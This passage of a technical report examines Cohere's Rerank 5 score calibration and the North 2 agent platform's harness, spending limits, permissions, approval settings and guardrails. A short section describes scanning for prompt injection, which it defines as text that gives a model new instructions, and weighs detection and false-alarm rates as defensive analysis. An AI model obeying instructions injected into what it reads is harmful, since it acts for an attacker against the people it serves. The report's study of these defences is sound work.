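| 0 to 0.33 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.085. This looks small even though the model overstates the relevance of its highest-scoring documents by 20 percentage points. Most documents score low, so the low bin gets the most weight in the average, but developers usually care most about the high bin.

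A low error doesn't imply a good ranking either. In this example, 28 of the 100 documents are useful, so a model that scored every document 0.28 would have zero error but couldn't rank them.

### Cohere's two tests

Cohere tested calibration on the two sets of human judgments it also used to check Rerank 5's ranking. For the first set, people graded 2,262 documents without seeing the models' scores. The grades, from lowest to highest, were "off-topic", "topical", "useful", "answers" and "complete". Cohere counted a document as useful if its average grade was "useful" or higher.

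The second set has 20,646 passages, the same number as the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning passage sets combined. NIST assessors graded the passages from 0 to 3, and Cohere counted grades 2 and 3 as useful. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) defines a grade 2 passage as one that has some answer to the query, though the answer may be unclear or hidden among other information. A grade 1 passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. Cohere's cutoff is therefore the natural one, and NIST's *TREC 2019* page also treats grade 1 passages as not relevant.

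The launch post on Releasebot gives these calibration errors:

| Model | NIST | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Rerank 5 Pro | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Rerank 5 Fast | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Voyage AI Rerank 3 | 0.307 | 0.234 |
| Voyage AI Rerank 3 Lite | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Rerank 4 Pro | 0.309 | 0.384 |

The older models and the competitors' models gave scores that were too high to read as probabilities. For example, of the documents that Voyage AI Rerank 3 scored around 0.55, the human graders found only 24% useful.

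Large errors are common among rerankers. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) reports an error of 0.257 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker-8B on NIST's judgments from 2019 to 2023. It also reports 0.075 for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions with a probability. That is much lower than the error of any competitor in Cohere's table. Rerank 5's figure is lower still, but the two studies used different years and different numbers of bins, so it is uncertain which model would have the lower error in a direct comparison.

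The human-graded set is probably the one from the RCP study, which had 2,268 documents and used the same scale. If so, it has two weaknesses as a test. All the documents came from the top five results of older rerankers, so the set includes those rerankers' mistakes but few of the documents they correctly ranked low. This could make some older models look more overconfident than they are. The graders' questions also resembled the criteria behind the metric that Cohere optimized its models against. That resemblance may explain the good calibration, since Schmidt and colleagues found that the metric's gains already matched the human grades with an error of 0.054. Cohere doesn't say how it calibrated Rerank 5.

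NIST's judgments avoid both problems and show nearly the same gap between Rerank 5 and the others, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But they cover only 97 queries (43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020), and the passages come from MS MARCO, which many rerankers train on. Neither set tests Rerank 5 on a company's contracts or internal notes.

### What a threshold makes possible

With calibrated scores, a developer can keep every document that scores above a threshold instead of a fixed number of documents. When the bank employee asks how much card provisions rose, perhaps only the credit-quality note scores above 0.5, and a fixed top five would add four useless documents. A question about every loan affected by a new rule might have 14 relevant documents, and a top five would drop nine of them. Far too many documents can pass the threshold on a broad question, so a maximum is still sensible.

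The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a useless document costs $c$ and a missing useful one costs $m$. Keeping a document with probability $p$ of being useful has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and dropping it has an expected cost of $pm$. Keeping it is better when

$$p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

If missing a relevant document is four times as bad as including a useless one, the threshold is 0.2. This works only if the scores are calibrated, because $p$ has to be a real probability.

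According to Cohere, a document is as likely to be useful as not when it scores 0.50 with Pro or 0.45 with Fast. A developer who switches from Pro to Fast and keeps a threshold of 0.50 will therefore lose some documents that are slightly more likely to be useful than not. These thresholds apply to whole documents. Context Focus has its own threshold for passages, and Cohere's calibration results don't cover passage scores.

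Cohere also recommends thresholds for noticing that a search found nothing relevant. An agent could then rewrite the query or say that it doesn't know, instead of answering from whatever ranked first. But "no document above 0.5" is weaker evidence than it seems. If the top five scores are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the chances are independent, the probability that none is useful is

$$0.80\times0.85\times0.90\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.55$$

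There would still be a 45% chance that at least one document is useful. For a question about a loan covenant, the agent should probably search again before giving up. Long documents can also cause false alarms if the default cutoff of 4,096 tokens removes the useful part.

Cohere hasn't published a test of how well Rerank 5 detects an empty result. An older experiment appears in Penha and Hauff's *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models* (2021). They trained rerankers based on BERT, an early Google language model, to choose replies in technical support conversations. They then removed the correct reply from half of the test cases and had a classifier use the scores to detect which cases lacked it. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.64 to 0.79 on familiar data, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. It fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when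 the candidates came from a different search method.

Penha and Hauff got better results by running the reranker repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and adding the spread of the scores as a signal. With changed candidates, F1 rose to between 0.65 and 0.94. Rerank 5 returns only one score per document, so it doesn't provide this spread, but it is a much newer model and may do better from scores alone.

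### When 0.7 doesn't mean 70%

Calibration depends on how common useful documents are among the candidates. Suppose a test set has 1,000 documents, 300 of them useful, and 100 documents score about 0.7. If the model is calibrated, 70 of those 100 are useful and 30 are not. Now suppose another set of 1,000 has only 30 useful documents, and scores are distributed within the useful and useless groups as before. The number of useful documents scoring about 0.7 falls from 70 to 7, while the number of useless ones rises from 30 to about 42 because the set has 970 useless documents instead of 700.

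| | Test set | Sparse collection |
|---|---|---|
| Useful documents in total | 300 | 30 |
| Useful documents scoring about 0.7 | 70 | 7 |
| Useless documents scoring about 0.7 | 30 | 42 |
| Real chance of being useful at 0.7 | 70% | 14% |

In general, if useful documents make up a share $\pi$ of the test set and $\pi'$ of the new collection, a score $s$ corresponds to a probability $p$ with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

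In the sparse collection, a document would need a score of about 0.93 to have an even chance of being useful.

This is a pessimistic case. If the additional useless documents are obviously unrelated to the question, like canteen menus, they will score near zero and 0.7 will still mean about 70%. But a first search selects documents that resemble the question, so many useless ones will be plausible, such as the mortgage report from the same quarter. Useful documents can easily be this rare in company searches. The question about card provisions might have one or two among 100 candidates. By comparison, roughly a quarter of NIST's judged passages from 2019 to 2023 appear to have been relevant, based on Dinzinger and colleagues' results.

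Cohere has some evidence against a large shift. Pro's even-odds point stayed between 0.47 and 0.53 across BRIGHT, NanoBEIR and ViDoRe V3. But Cohere doesn't say which judgments it used or how common useful documents were. An average over a benchmark can also hide differences between queries. If documents scoring 0.7 are useful 90% of the time for half the queries and 50% for the other half, the average is still 70%, which matches the score.

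Penha and Hauff found that their rerankers' calibration error was 4.6 times as high on average in a new domain, and 7.9 times as high when a different method chose the irrelevant candidates. The errors were small, at most 0.05, but those tests used equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies. Calibration worsened as the researchers added more irrelevant replies. A company that replaces BM25 with Embed 5 as its first search also changes the candidates, so it should recheck its threshold even if it keeps the same reranker.

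The other condition is that the model's scores use the same definition of "useful" as the user. Dinzinger and colleagues asked Jev whether each passage answered the query, which matches NIST's definition, and got the error of 0.075. When they asked whether the passage was relevant, defined as answering the query or containing information that directly addresses it, the error tripled to 0.224, though the ranking barely changed.

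Rerank 5 doesn't accept instructions, so its definition of relevance stays fixed. Suppose a compliance officer needs documents that fully settle a question, and only half of the documents people call useful do so. A document scored 0.7 then has a 70% chance of being useful but only a 35% chance of settling the question.

Good calibration also can't make up for weaker ranking. Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage that scored at least 0.5 and measured F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are kept. Prism-4B, a reranker, scored 51.0. Kev-4B, built on the same Qwen model but trained for general yes-or-no decisions, scored 42.6 despite being better calibrated. Between two larger models that ranked about equally well, the better calibrated one scored higher, at 57.2 compared with 48.3. Since Rerank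 5 also ranks well in Cohere's tests, its calibration should be useful in practice.

### Checking and correcting the scores

ZeroEntropy's *Score Calibration (Rerankers)* advises developers to revalidate the threshold in each new domain and never to carry over a rule such as "trust anything above 0.7". ZeroEntropy gives this advice even though it promotes its own training method as a way to keep scores consistent across domains.

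To check Rerank 5, a company could run a few hundred real queries through its own first-stage search and rerank the candidates. Staff would then label documents from every score range, not just the top results, using a written definition of "useful" and without seeing the scores. More than one person should grade each document, since two graders in Cohere's study were within one step of each other only 77.8% of the time.

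If $u$ is the share of documents in a score range that are useful, an estimate of $u$ from $n$ labelled documents has a standard error of about $\sqrt{u(1-u)/n}$. For a share of 70%, the error is 6.5 points with 50 labels and 3.2 with 200. Fifty labels are enough to notice if only 40% of documents scored around 0.7 are useful, but not to distinguish 70% from 65%. Scores for the same query tend to be right or wrong together, so it's better to label a few documents from each of many queries than many documents from a few queries.

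If the scores are off, the company can correct them without changing the model. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the labelled examples:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right)$$

The documents stay in the same order as long as $a$ is positive. Changing $b$ corrects for a different share of useful documents, as in the sparse collection. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that sets $b$ to zero, so it makes scores more or less extreme but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It can work very well with suitable labels. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), it cut the error from 0.183 to 0.013 for a model that judged shopping results.

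Fitting the correction to unsuitable labels can make the probabilities much worse. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on MS MARCO queries, which have about one labelled relevant passage each, and applied it to NIST's queries, which have many more. The corrected probabilities were far too low, and Prism-4B's F1 at the 0.5 cutoff fell from 51.0 to 5.7. A company that fits its correction to clicks could make the same mistake, because employees often open one good document and ignore the others.

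A developer who needs only one cutoff can skip the correction. Elastic describes fitting a smooth curve to labelled examples and finding the score at which the expected label reaches the desired level. For the bank, that might be the score above which staff found at least half of the documents useful.

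## North 2: how its agents carry out work

When Cohere announced North in January 2025, it was mainly a chat window connected to company data. Employees could use Cohere's Command language models to find documents and analyze earnings reports, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and they could build agents for narrow jobs such as onboarding new hires. Cohere first ran an early access program, and BetaKit's *Cohere launches customizable enterprise AI workspace platform North* named the bank RBC as a partner. Cohere made North generally available in August 2025. By then, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, North could also produce budget proposals and update sales records, and employees could inspect how it had made each result.

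Cohere's *Introducing North Automations* (July 2026) said that one-off agents solve narrow tasks but don't follow work across systems and teams. North 2 came ten weeks later. *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026) listed its features as a rebuilt system for multistep tasks, memory between sessions, skills, shared libraries, and the ability to make slide decks, dashboards and small apps from a typed request. Cohere still updates version 1.15, which also has skills and a code sandbox, according to release notes collected by Releasebot.

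### The harness, step by step

The agent harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of the task and runs its steps. A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or send a message by itself. Cohere's *Agent Harness*, an explainer from 30 November, explains that the model requests actions and the harness controls whether and how they happen. The explainer is about harnesses in general, but North's release notes mention many of the same parts.

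Suppose a credit officer at the bank oversees loans to 40 private companies and writes a memo every Monday about those whose risk has changed. The borrowers' accounts are in SharePoint, the loan agreements are in an internal library, and news of funding rounds comes from PitchBook, a database on private companies. A run could go like this:

1. A schedule starts the job at 6 a.m. The harness sends the model the task, its operating instructions and a description of each available tool.
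2. The model makes a plan: compare each borrower's latest accounts with its loan terms, look for outside news, and write up the exceptions.
3. The model requests a tool. If the rules allow it, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model uses the result to choose its next step. The loop may repeat dozens of times, and the harness records which borrowers are finished and which files exist.
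5. One borrower, Alder Foods, has $84 million of debt and $20 million of annual earnings. That is a ratio of 4.2, and its loan allows 4.0. The bank wants a person to decide whether the memo calls this a breach, so the harness pauses.
6. The officer approves the wording at 9 a.m. The harness continues from the stored state, and North produces a Word document with citations.

A tool request is just a short piece of structured text. In step 3 it might look like this (the names are invented):

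```
{"tool": "search_library",
 "arguments": {"library": "Loan agreements",
               "query": "Alder Foods maximum debt to earnings"}}
```

Stored state is what makes the three-hour pause possible. Without it, the run would have to start again at 9 a.m.

Much of a harness's work is less visible. An update on 20 October stopped oversized file results from exceeding the model's context limit, the most text it can process at once. The same update made Deep Research, North's feature for long reports, write in a single pass instead of repeatedly critiquing and revising its drafts. Cohere lists this as an improvement, and it should save time and tokens, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. The release note includes no comparison of reports from before and after the change.

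### What an agent has to work with

Memory lets an agent keep context between sessions. The officer could explain once that the bank measures debt at the end of the quarter, and the agent would apply that every Monday. Paul Teyssier of Cohere told Kerner that context now lasts longer across sessions and agents, but gave no figure. Memory is poorly suited to facts that expire. For example, if Alder Foods had a waiver that ended in September, an agent that still remembered the waiver might not report the breach.

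Facts of that kind belong in a library, a shared collection of documents that agents can search. Kerner cites a July survey by VentureBeat in which 68% of companies had traced an agent's confident but wrong answer to missing or inconsistent business context in the previous six months. Libraries help with missing context, but they help with inconsistency only if somebody maintains them, because an agent that finds two versions of the lending policy may follow the old one.

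A skill packages a method for doing a task. It can contain up to 1,000 files and 50 MB, so a credit-memo skill could hold the bank's template, its definition of earnings and a few good past memos. If the bank changes the definition, someone edits the skill once instead of correcting every agent. Employees can also share whole agents, so another lending team doesn't have to build the same one.

Automations are for work that repeats. Unlike an agent, an automation follows steps a person laid out in advance, though a step can still use a model. In Cohere's *North · Automations*, the user describes a goal in plain language, edits the proposed plan and tests the automation before publishing it. A schedule or another program can then start it. North 2 added templates and a drag-and-drop builder. The Monday memo suits an automation because it must cover all 40 borrowers every week. An agent is better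 for a follow-up question about why Alder's profit margin fell, since nobody knows in advance which documents will matter.

Connectors give both of them access to outside systems. The PitchBook connector arrived on 26 October for customers with their own PitchBook license, and every figure it supplies has a citation. It's less clear when other financial data became available. S&P Global (2026) announced in June that customers could already use its data in North, but in October Riley still listed that connector as planned. Cohere's *Crunchbase in North* announced access to more than five million company profiles on 17 November, although the release notes mark that connector as alpha, an early test stage. For other systems, North supports MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

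The code sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run Python. This helps with the memo because language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes, while code will divide 84 by 20 correctly every time. The sandbox also saves space in the model's context window. A table of loan balances with 5,000 rows and 12 columns takes about 240,000 tokens at four tokens per cell, nearly twice what Cohere's Command A+ accepts. An alpha feature that Cohere added to version 1.15 in October lets a file from an MCP tool go straight into the sandbox, so the model can write code to analyze the table without reading all of it. The answer will still be wrong if the model misreads the data, for example by assuming that a column in thousands of dollars is in millions.

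The finished work can be a document, spreadsheet, slide deck, dashboard or small app. The officer might ask for a dashboard that sorts the 40 borrowers by how close they are to their limits. But the automation can't email the memo, because the new Outlook feature doesn't work in automations. Even outside automations, North only saves email drafts, and each draft needs the user's approval. The officer would have to send the memo by hand.

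### Choosing the model

North runs Cohere's own models or models the customer already uses. Cohere's main model for this kind of work is Command A+, which uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each token, making it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. It accepts 128,000 tokens of input and can write up to 64,000. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone run it, modify it and sell products based on it without paying Cohere. Cohere describes it as the strongest agentic model in the Command family, which compares it only with Cohere's own older models.

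Release notes also mention models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock service, and vLLM, open-source software that companies use to run models themselves. The quality of North 2's work therefore depends on the model it uses. The same credit-memo agent may interpret a complicated loan agreement correctly with one model and incorrectly with another, and better orchestration can't fully compensate for a model's errors in interpreting the text.

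Switching models also takes more than choosing a new name from a menu, because providers differ in how they handle tool requests, citations and a model's earlier reasoning. In October and November, Cohere fixed several problems of this type:

- Claude models returned an error if the customer had set a custom temperature (a setting for how random the output is) while extended thinking was on.
- Follow-up requests to OpenAI and vLLM models included earlier reasoning in a format that those providers didn't accept.
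- Citations from some models appeared as raw text.
- Tool requests failed with some models when a turn contained only reasoning, which could stop a Deep Research report.

Frequent fixes are normal for software that supports so many providers, and they suggest that customers run outside models. Still, a bank that changes models should retest its agents on old cases before relying on them.

Automations allow a different model at each step, which can save a lot of money. A small model could extract debt and earnings from a set of accounts, which is fairly easy, and a larger one could handle the harder task of judging whether a change in ownership makes a loan riskier. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token and handles 90% of the tokens, the total bill falls by 81%. The saving disappears quickly if the small model misreads the accounts and staff have to correct the memo.

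### What version 2.1 added

Cohere released North 2.1 on 13 November. Most of its notable additions for agents are unfinished and are labelled alpha (the earlier stage) or beta.

| Feature | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | An agent hands tasks to other published agents | Alpha; administrators turn it on |
| Agent Builder assistant | Helps build agents and explains failed test cases | Beta; on by default |
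| Breakage alerts | Notify the owner when an agent or automation loses something it needs | Beta |
| Excel, Word and PowerPoint add-ins | Open a North chat beside the file | Beta |
| Outlook drafts | Write emails and replies for the user to send | Beta |
| Editing in the file preview | Corrects a generated Word or Excel file without generating it again | Alpha; off by default |
| Standalone apps | Let users share an app separately from the chat that produced it | Alpha |
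| Slack connector | Searches messages, and sends them if the user approves | Generally available |

Subagents could make the biggest difference to a job like the credit memo. Suppose each of the 40 borrowers needs five searches that return 3,000 tokens each. A single agent would collect 600,000 tokens of results, far more than Command A+ can accept. A model that could hold them all would still process about 60 million tokens in total, because the conversation is resent at every step. If the parent agent gives each borrower to a subagent with its own short conversation, each subagent processes 45,000 tokens of search results, or 1.8 million for all 40. A 500-token summary from each subagent adds about 0.4 million for the parent, bringing the total to about 2.2 million.

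The summary is the weak point, because if a subagent overlooks a side letter that changes Alder's debt limit, the parent has no sign that anything is missing. The bank could require each summary to quote the clause and figures it relied on, which would make errors easier to find but use a few more tokens.

An evaluation run tests an agent on a set of cases before anyone depends on it. The bank might use 30 past borrower reviews for which the right conclusion is known. In version 2.1, the builder can go through the failed cases with an AI assistant, which might point out, for example, that the agent kept using last year's accounts. That should speed up repairs, but a small test still gives only a rough estimate of the agent's pass rate. If an agent passes 27 of 30 cases, its measured pass rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. If the builder keeps adjusting the agent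 until it passes the same 30 cases, the score will also overstate how well it performs on new ones, so it helps to keep some cases back for a final check.

The alerts cover a different kind of failure, in which a model, connector, library or skill that an agent depends on becomes unavailable. For example, Cohere will remove its old Google Drive tool in version 2.2, and customers have to recreate their connections before they upgrade. With the alerts on, the owner of an affected automation receives a notification, and the assistant suggests a replacement if it can find one. The release notes don't describe alerts for wrong results. If a borrower changes the layout of its accounts and the automation starts reading the wrong column, the owner may get no alert because every component still works.

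The Office add-ins are simpler. In Excel, North can write formulas, build pivot tables and look for formula errors. In Word, it can edit and translate text and add comments or footnotes. In PowerPoint, it can rearrange slides and find overlapping shapes. The officer could use them to fix the memo without moving it back and forth between programs.

### How well do the agents work?

Cohere gave Kerner no performance benchmarks for North 2. Teyssier said that applications are harder to benchmark than models and that Cohere was working on data it could share. This explanation has some merit, since results depend on each customer's model, documents and instructions. But Cohere could hold those constant and compare the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. Without such a test, no public data support its statement that the redesign makes multistep work more reliable.

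In a January 2025 evaluation by Cohere, the first version of North beat Microsoft Copilot and Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder on finance, HR, customer support and IT tasks. Maginative's *Cohere Launches North, a Secure AI Workspace for Enterprise Productivity* reports that North also cut the average time for tasks requiring company knowledge to less than a fifth, with no loss of response quality. Cohere ran the test itself, and all three companies have since changed their products and models, so the results are of little use to someone choosing a platform now.

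Customer evidence is also older than North 2. Cohere (2026) described in February how the cloud company CoreWeave put North into its Slack-based customer support within 90 days. North sorted incoming requests and gathered background information, and Cohere credits it with more accurate routing and faster solutions. The story's key takeaways include no figures for these improvements and no comparison group, which matters because support teams that reorganize around a new tool often make other improvements at the same time. RBC's chief science officer said on Cohere's product page that the bank was "pleased with our results to date", but also gave no figure.

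The closest measured evidence is the search agent's 58% accuracy in Cohere's Rerank 5 test. That agent wasn't North, and many of the questions were deliberately difficult, but the result is still a reason not to assume that good search alone leads to reliable answers.

Long tasks also give small errors more chances to occur. If a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

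$$P(\text{no errors})=p^{\,n}$$

The Monday memo might rely on five figures for each of 40 borrowers, or 200 in total. If the agent gets each figure right 99.5% of the time, the memo will rely on one wrong figure on average, and only 37% of memos will have every figure right. Checks inside the automation can improve these odds. For example, it could read each figure with two different models and stop if they disagree, though both models can make the same mistake.

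The officer can easily catch an error that creates a false breach, because it appears in the memo and the officer opens the cited accounts. But if an error hides a real breach, the memo leaves that borrower out. If the officer also checks eight randomly chosen borrowers among the 39 that the memo doesn't mention, the chance of finding one hidden breach that week is only about 20%. A better design would list all 40 ratios with links to their sources, so the officer could spot an odd number.

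### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft is the hardest competitor to displace in offices that already use its software. Its Copilot assistant has worked inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint since 2023, while North's add-ins for the same programs are in beta and an administrator has to install them. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that agents built with its Copilot Studio tool could delegate tasks to one another, a year and a half before North's subagents reached alpha.

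Cohere and Microsoft differ less in model choice than Cohere's marketing implies. Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot alongside OpenAI's in September 2025, and Copilot Studio can use others from Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. North's advantage is that a customer can run the whole system on its own hardware and, according to Teyssier, can also replace the harness, search and embedding components. A bank that already keeps its files and email in Microsoft's cloud may not need that.

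Google launched Gemini Enterprise in October 2025. Like North, it lets employees build agents without writing code and connects to other companies' software, including Microsoft 365, Salesforce and SAP. Google also builds its Gemini models into Docs and Sheets. North 2.1 has add-ins only for Microsoft's programs, so a company that works mainly in Google's would have to use North in a separate window.

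In VentureBeat's July survey, 41% of the 61 companies that named a single main platform for running agents chose Microsoft. Anthropic had 28%, the open-source tools LangChain and LangGraph 10%, and OpenAI 7%. The companies chose to take part, and only 25 of them picked Microsoft, so the exact shares mean little. A bank deciding between North and Copilot would learn more by giving both the same 30 borrower reviews, running the same model where possible, and counting the errors and the minutes its staff spend correcting them.

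## North 2: limits on spending, access and actions

The agent that writes the bank's Monday memo uses tokens, searches confidential files and may be able to change records in other programs. North 2 has controls for all three, most of them in North Admin, the console where a company's administrators decide which models and features each employee can use.

### Spending

The new cost controls include user quotas, rate limits and organization-wide caps, according to Cohere. A quota limits how much one person can use in a given period, a rate limit restricts how fast they can use it, and a cap limits the whole company's use. Administrators set request and token rates for users or groups, according to Kerner. They can also follow usage in real time by model, user, department and agent, and set alerts to warn teams before a limit takes effect.

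Suppose the bank gives each of 500 employees a daily quota of 2 million tokens and caps the whole company at 400 million. The quotas add up to a billion tokens, two and a half times the cap. This usually causes no trouble, because few people use their full quota. If the average employee uses 500,000 tokens between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the total is 250 million, which is under the cap.

One Monday the memo automation starts at 6 a.m., gets an error from a tool and keeps retrying. It makes 20 model calls a minute with 50,000 tokens each, or 60 million tokens an hour. What happens next depends on which limits apply to it:

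| Limits on the automation | Result |
|---|---|
| Company cap only | The bank reaches the cap at about 11:20 a.m., and all 500 employees lose access |
| Cap, plus a rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute | The automation wastes 144 million tokens by 6 p.m., but the bank's total is 394 million and everyone can keep working |
| Cap, plus its owner's daily quota | The automation stops after two minutes |

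In the first case, the average employee has used only 8% of their quota when access ends. An alert at 80% of the cap would arrive at about 10:20, leaving just under an hour to find the cause. An alert on the automation's own usage could arrive within minutes.

The owner's quota stops the automation fastest, but it could also stop a normal run. Even with subagents, the memo needs about 2.2 million tokens for search results and summaries, so the run would hit the limit shortly before finishing. The bank would need a higher quota for people who own automations. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* similarly recommends grouping employees by how they use AI instead of by their place in the organization chart.

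The bank should also test whether an automation counts toward its owner's quota, and what happens to work in progress when a limit takes effect. In ChatGPT Enterprise, a task may finish slightly over the user's limit, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. ChatGPT Enterprise also applies user limits and the company's cap independently, so raising one employee's limit doesn't raise the cap.

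A token limit doesn't cap spending in dollars, because switching an automation to a model that costs ten times as much per token raises the bill tenfold for the same number of tokens. If the bank runs the models on its own chips, the limit mainly keeps computing capacity free for other users.

Many companies can't stop an agent while it is overspending. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported that 21% of the 107 enterprises in VentureBeat's July survey only monitored agent spending after the fact, for example in logs. Another 30% relied on caps or throttling built into their platform, 25% had built their own gateway to intercept runaway agents, and a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. Cheaper models reduce the cost of a runaway agent but don't stop it, so the share without a real-time stop may be higher than 21%.

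The companies chose to take part, and even a random sample of 107 would have a margin of error of about eight points. The difference between enterprises with more than 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%) therefore means little.

IDC (2026) put average spending on agents at $117,558 a month, or about $3,900 a day, among enterprises that can see their costs. At that rate, an agent that doubled the bill would add about $3,900 if it were stopped after a day, but almost $118,000 if it went unnoticed for a month.

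Competing products have spending limits too. Kerner notes that administrators can set monthly limits for each agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and limits for groups and individuals in ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. Those limits cover only each provider's own platform, while North's can cover models from several providers, as long as employees use them through North.

### Access to features and documents

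North Admin assigns permissions through roles and works with the identity system a company already has. In version 2.1, people with a custom role can manage users or groups without full administrator access, according to the release notes on Releasebot. Separate permissions control who can share a skill with particular colleagues and who can share it with the whole organization. Narrow roles limit the damage if someone makes a mistake or loses control of an account.

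North follows the source system's permissions for documents, so two colleagues can get different answers to the same question. An alpha feature attaches a library to a shared project, but each person still sees results only from libraries they could already use.

Search can still expose a file if its permissions were wrong. For example, a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole bank can open may have gone unnoticed for years, but a question about pay could bring it up immediately. A company should review its most widely shared folders before connecting them.

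Changes in access can also take time to reach a search system, because many systems store a copy of each document's permissions in the index. If that copy updates once an hour, an employee who leaves a team could still find the team's files for up to an hour. The bank can measure the delay by removing a test user's access and repeating a search.

Permissions on the source documents also don't control who reads the finished memo. If the automation runs with the officer's access, it can put figures from restricted loan files into a document that other people receive. The memo needs its own access rules, at least as strict as those on the most sensitive file it draws from.

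### Actions and approvals

North 2.1 divides the actions of each MCP tool into those that only read data and those that write or delete it. For write and delete actions, the user chooses one of three settings:

| Setting | What North does |
|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs the action without asking |
| Ask for permission | Waits for the user to approve or deny the action |
| Don't allow | Blocks the action and tells the model it isn't allowed |

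The "Don't allow" setting is new. Telling the model about the block helps because the model might otherwise mistake it for a temporary fault and keep trying. Users can choose a setting for each action, and it applies in every agent and project where they use the tool. The officer could choose to always allow comments on a borrower's record, require approval for changes to its risk rating, and block deletions.

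Read-only actions can still disclose information. A web search changes nothing at the bank, but it sends the query to an outside company. Separating read-only actions from others also depends on correct labels, since an action called "refresh" might load a record or overwrite it. The bank should check the labels on any tool that can access important data.

Before approving an action, the user can open the request and see the exact inputs. Until version 2.1 the user could also edit them. Now, to change an input, the user has to deny the request and ask the agent to try again. The release note gives no reason for the change, but it does ensure that the action always matches what the model requested. If the officer had corrected a loan number by hand, the model might have used the wrong number in its next step. However, fixing even one digit now takes another model call, and the officer has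 to check the whole request again.

North's limits are strictest for email, which it can only save as drafts for a person to send. It can send Slack messages once the user approves them. Kerner also describes autonomy policies, which restrict agents to authorized actions and refer critical decisions to a person.

### Guardrails and skill scans

Guardrails scan prompts and responses for personal information and for prompt injection, which is text meant to give the model new instructions. Administrators can apply them to individual agents. For example, an HR agent may need to handle home addresses, while an agent that answers questions about lending policy does not.

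The release notes give no detection rates, and even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose North scans 100,000 texts a day, and ten contain hidden instructions. If the scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. If the bank blocks every flagged text, it will lose those 1,000 harmless ones too. If it only warns people, they will soon ignore the warnings.

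HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, announced in June that it would help protect North against prompt injection and data leaks while agents run. Kerner quotes a statement supplied by Cohere in which HiddenLayer's chief technology officer, Jacob Rideout, said his team turned on its own agent workflows only once it could see and control what the agents were doing. However, HiddenLayer is Cohere's partner, and the statement includes no measurements.

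North also scans skills for security problems. A skill may include code as well as instructions, and a flawed skill can affect every agent that uses it. In version 2.1, the skills list flags only skills that need attention. Each finding shows the rule behind it, the type of threat and a recommended fix. If an administrator marks a finding as a false positive, North saves the reason in its audit records.

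### Retention periods and marks of origin

Most of North's controls over stored and generated content are unfinished:

| Feature | Stage | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Retention periods for the platform and for conversations | Alpha | An administrator turns them on |
| Retention for files in local libraries | Alpha | Applies once retention is on |
| Signed origin records for generated files | Beta | Off by default |
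| Watermarks in generated text | Alpha | The release note doesn't give the default |

When retention is on, North permanently deletes files uploaded to a local library once they are older than the chosen period. It also deletes their entries in the search index, so a search can't return the old text. The rule doesn't cover libraries synced from other systems or an employee's personal "My files" area, so an old loan agreement could disappear from the library while a copy survives in My files. A bank that chooses too short a period could also lose records it has to keep for years.

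The signed origin records use Content Credentials, an open standard also called C2PA. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. A recipient outside the bank can then verify that AI generated the file and that it came from the bank's North system. If someone later changes Alder Foods' debt in the file from $84 million to $48 million, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signature doesn't show that the original figure was right. People can also remove these records, so a file without a signature may still be AI-generated.

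A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Cohere's release note doesn't describe its method, but John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known one in 2023. At each step, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary, say half, as preferred, and the model picks preferred tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts them. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are preferred, the strength of the evidence is

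$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

With 130 preferred tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score that high. With 13 out of 20, the share is the same but $z$ is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would score that high. A watermark of this kind can identify a memo but usually not a single sentence, and heavy rewriting weakens it. Cohere's version works only with models that Cohere hosts, so it wouldn't mark text from a model the bank runs itself.

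### Hidden instructions, false memories and careless approvals

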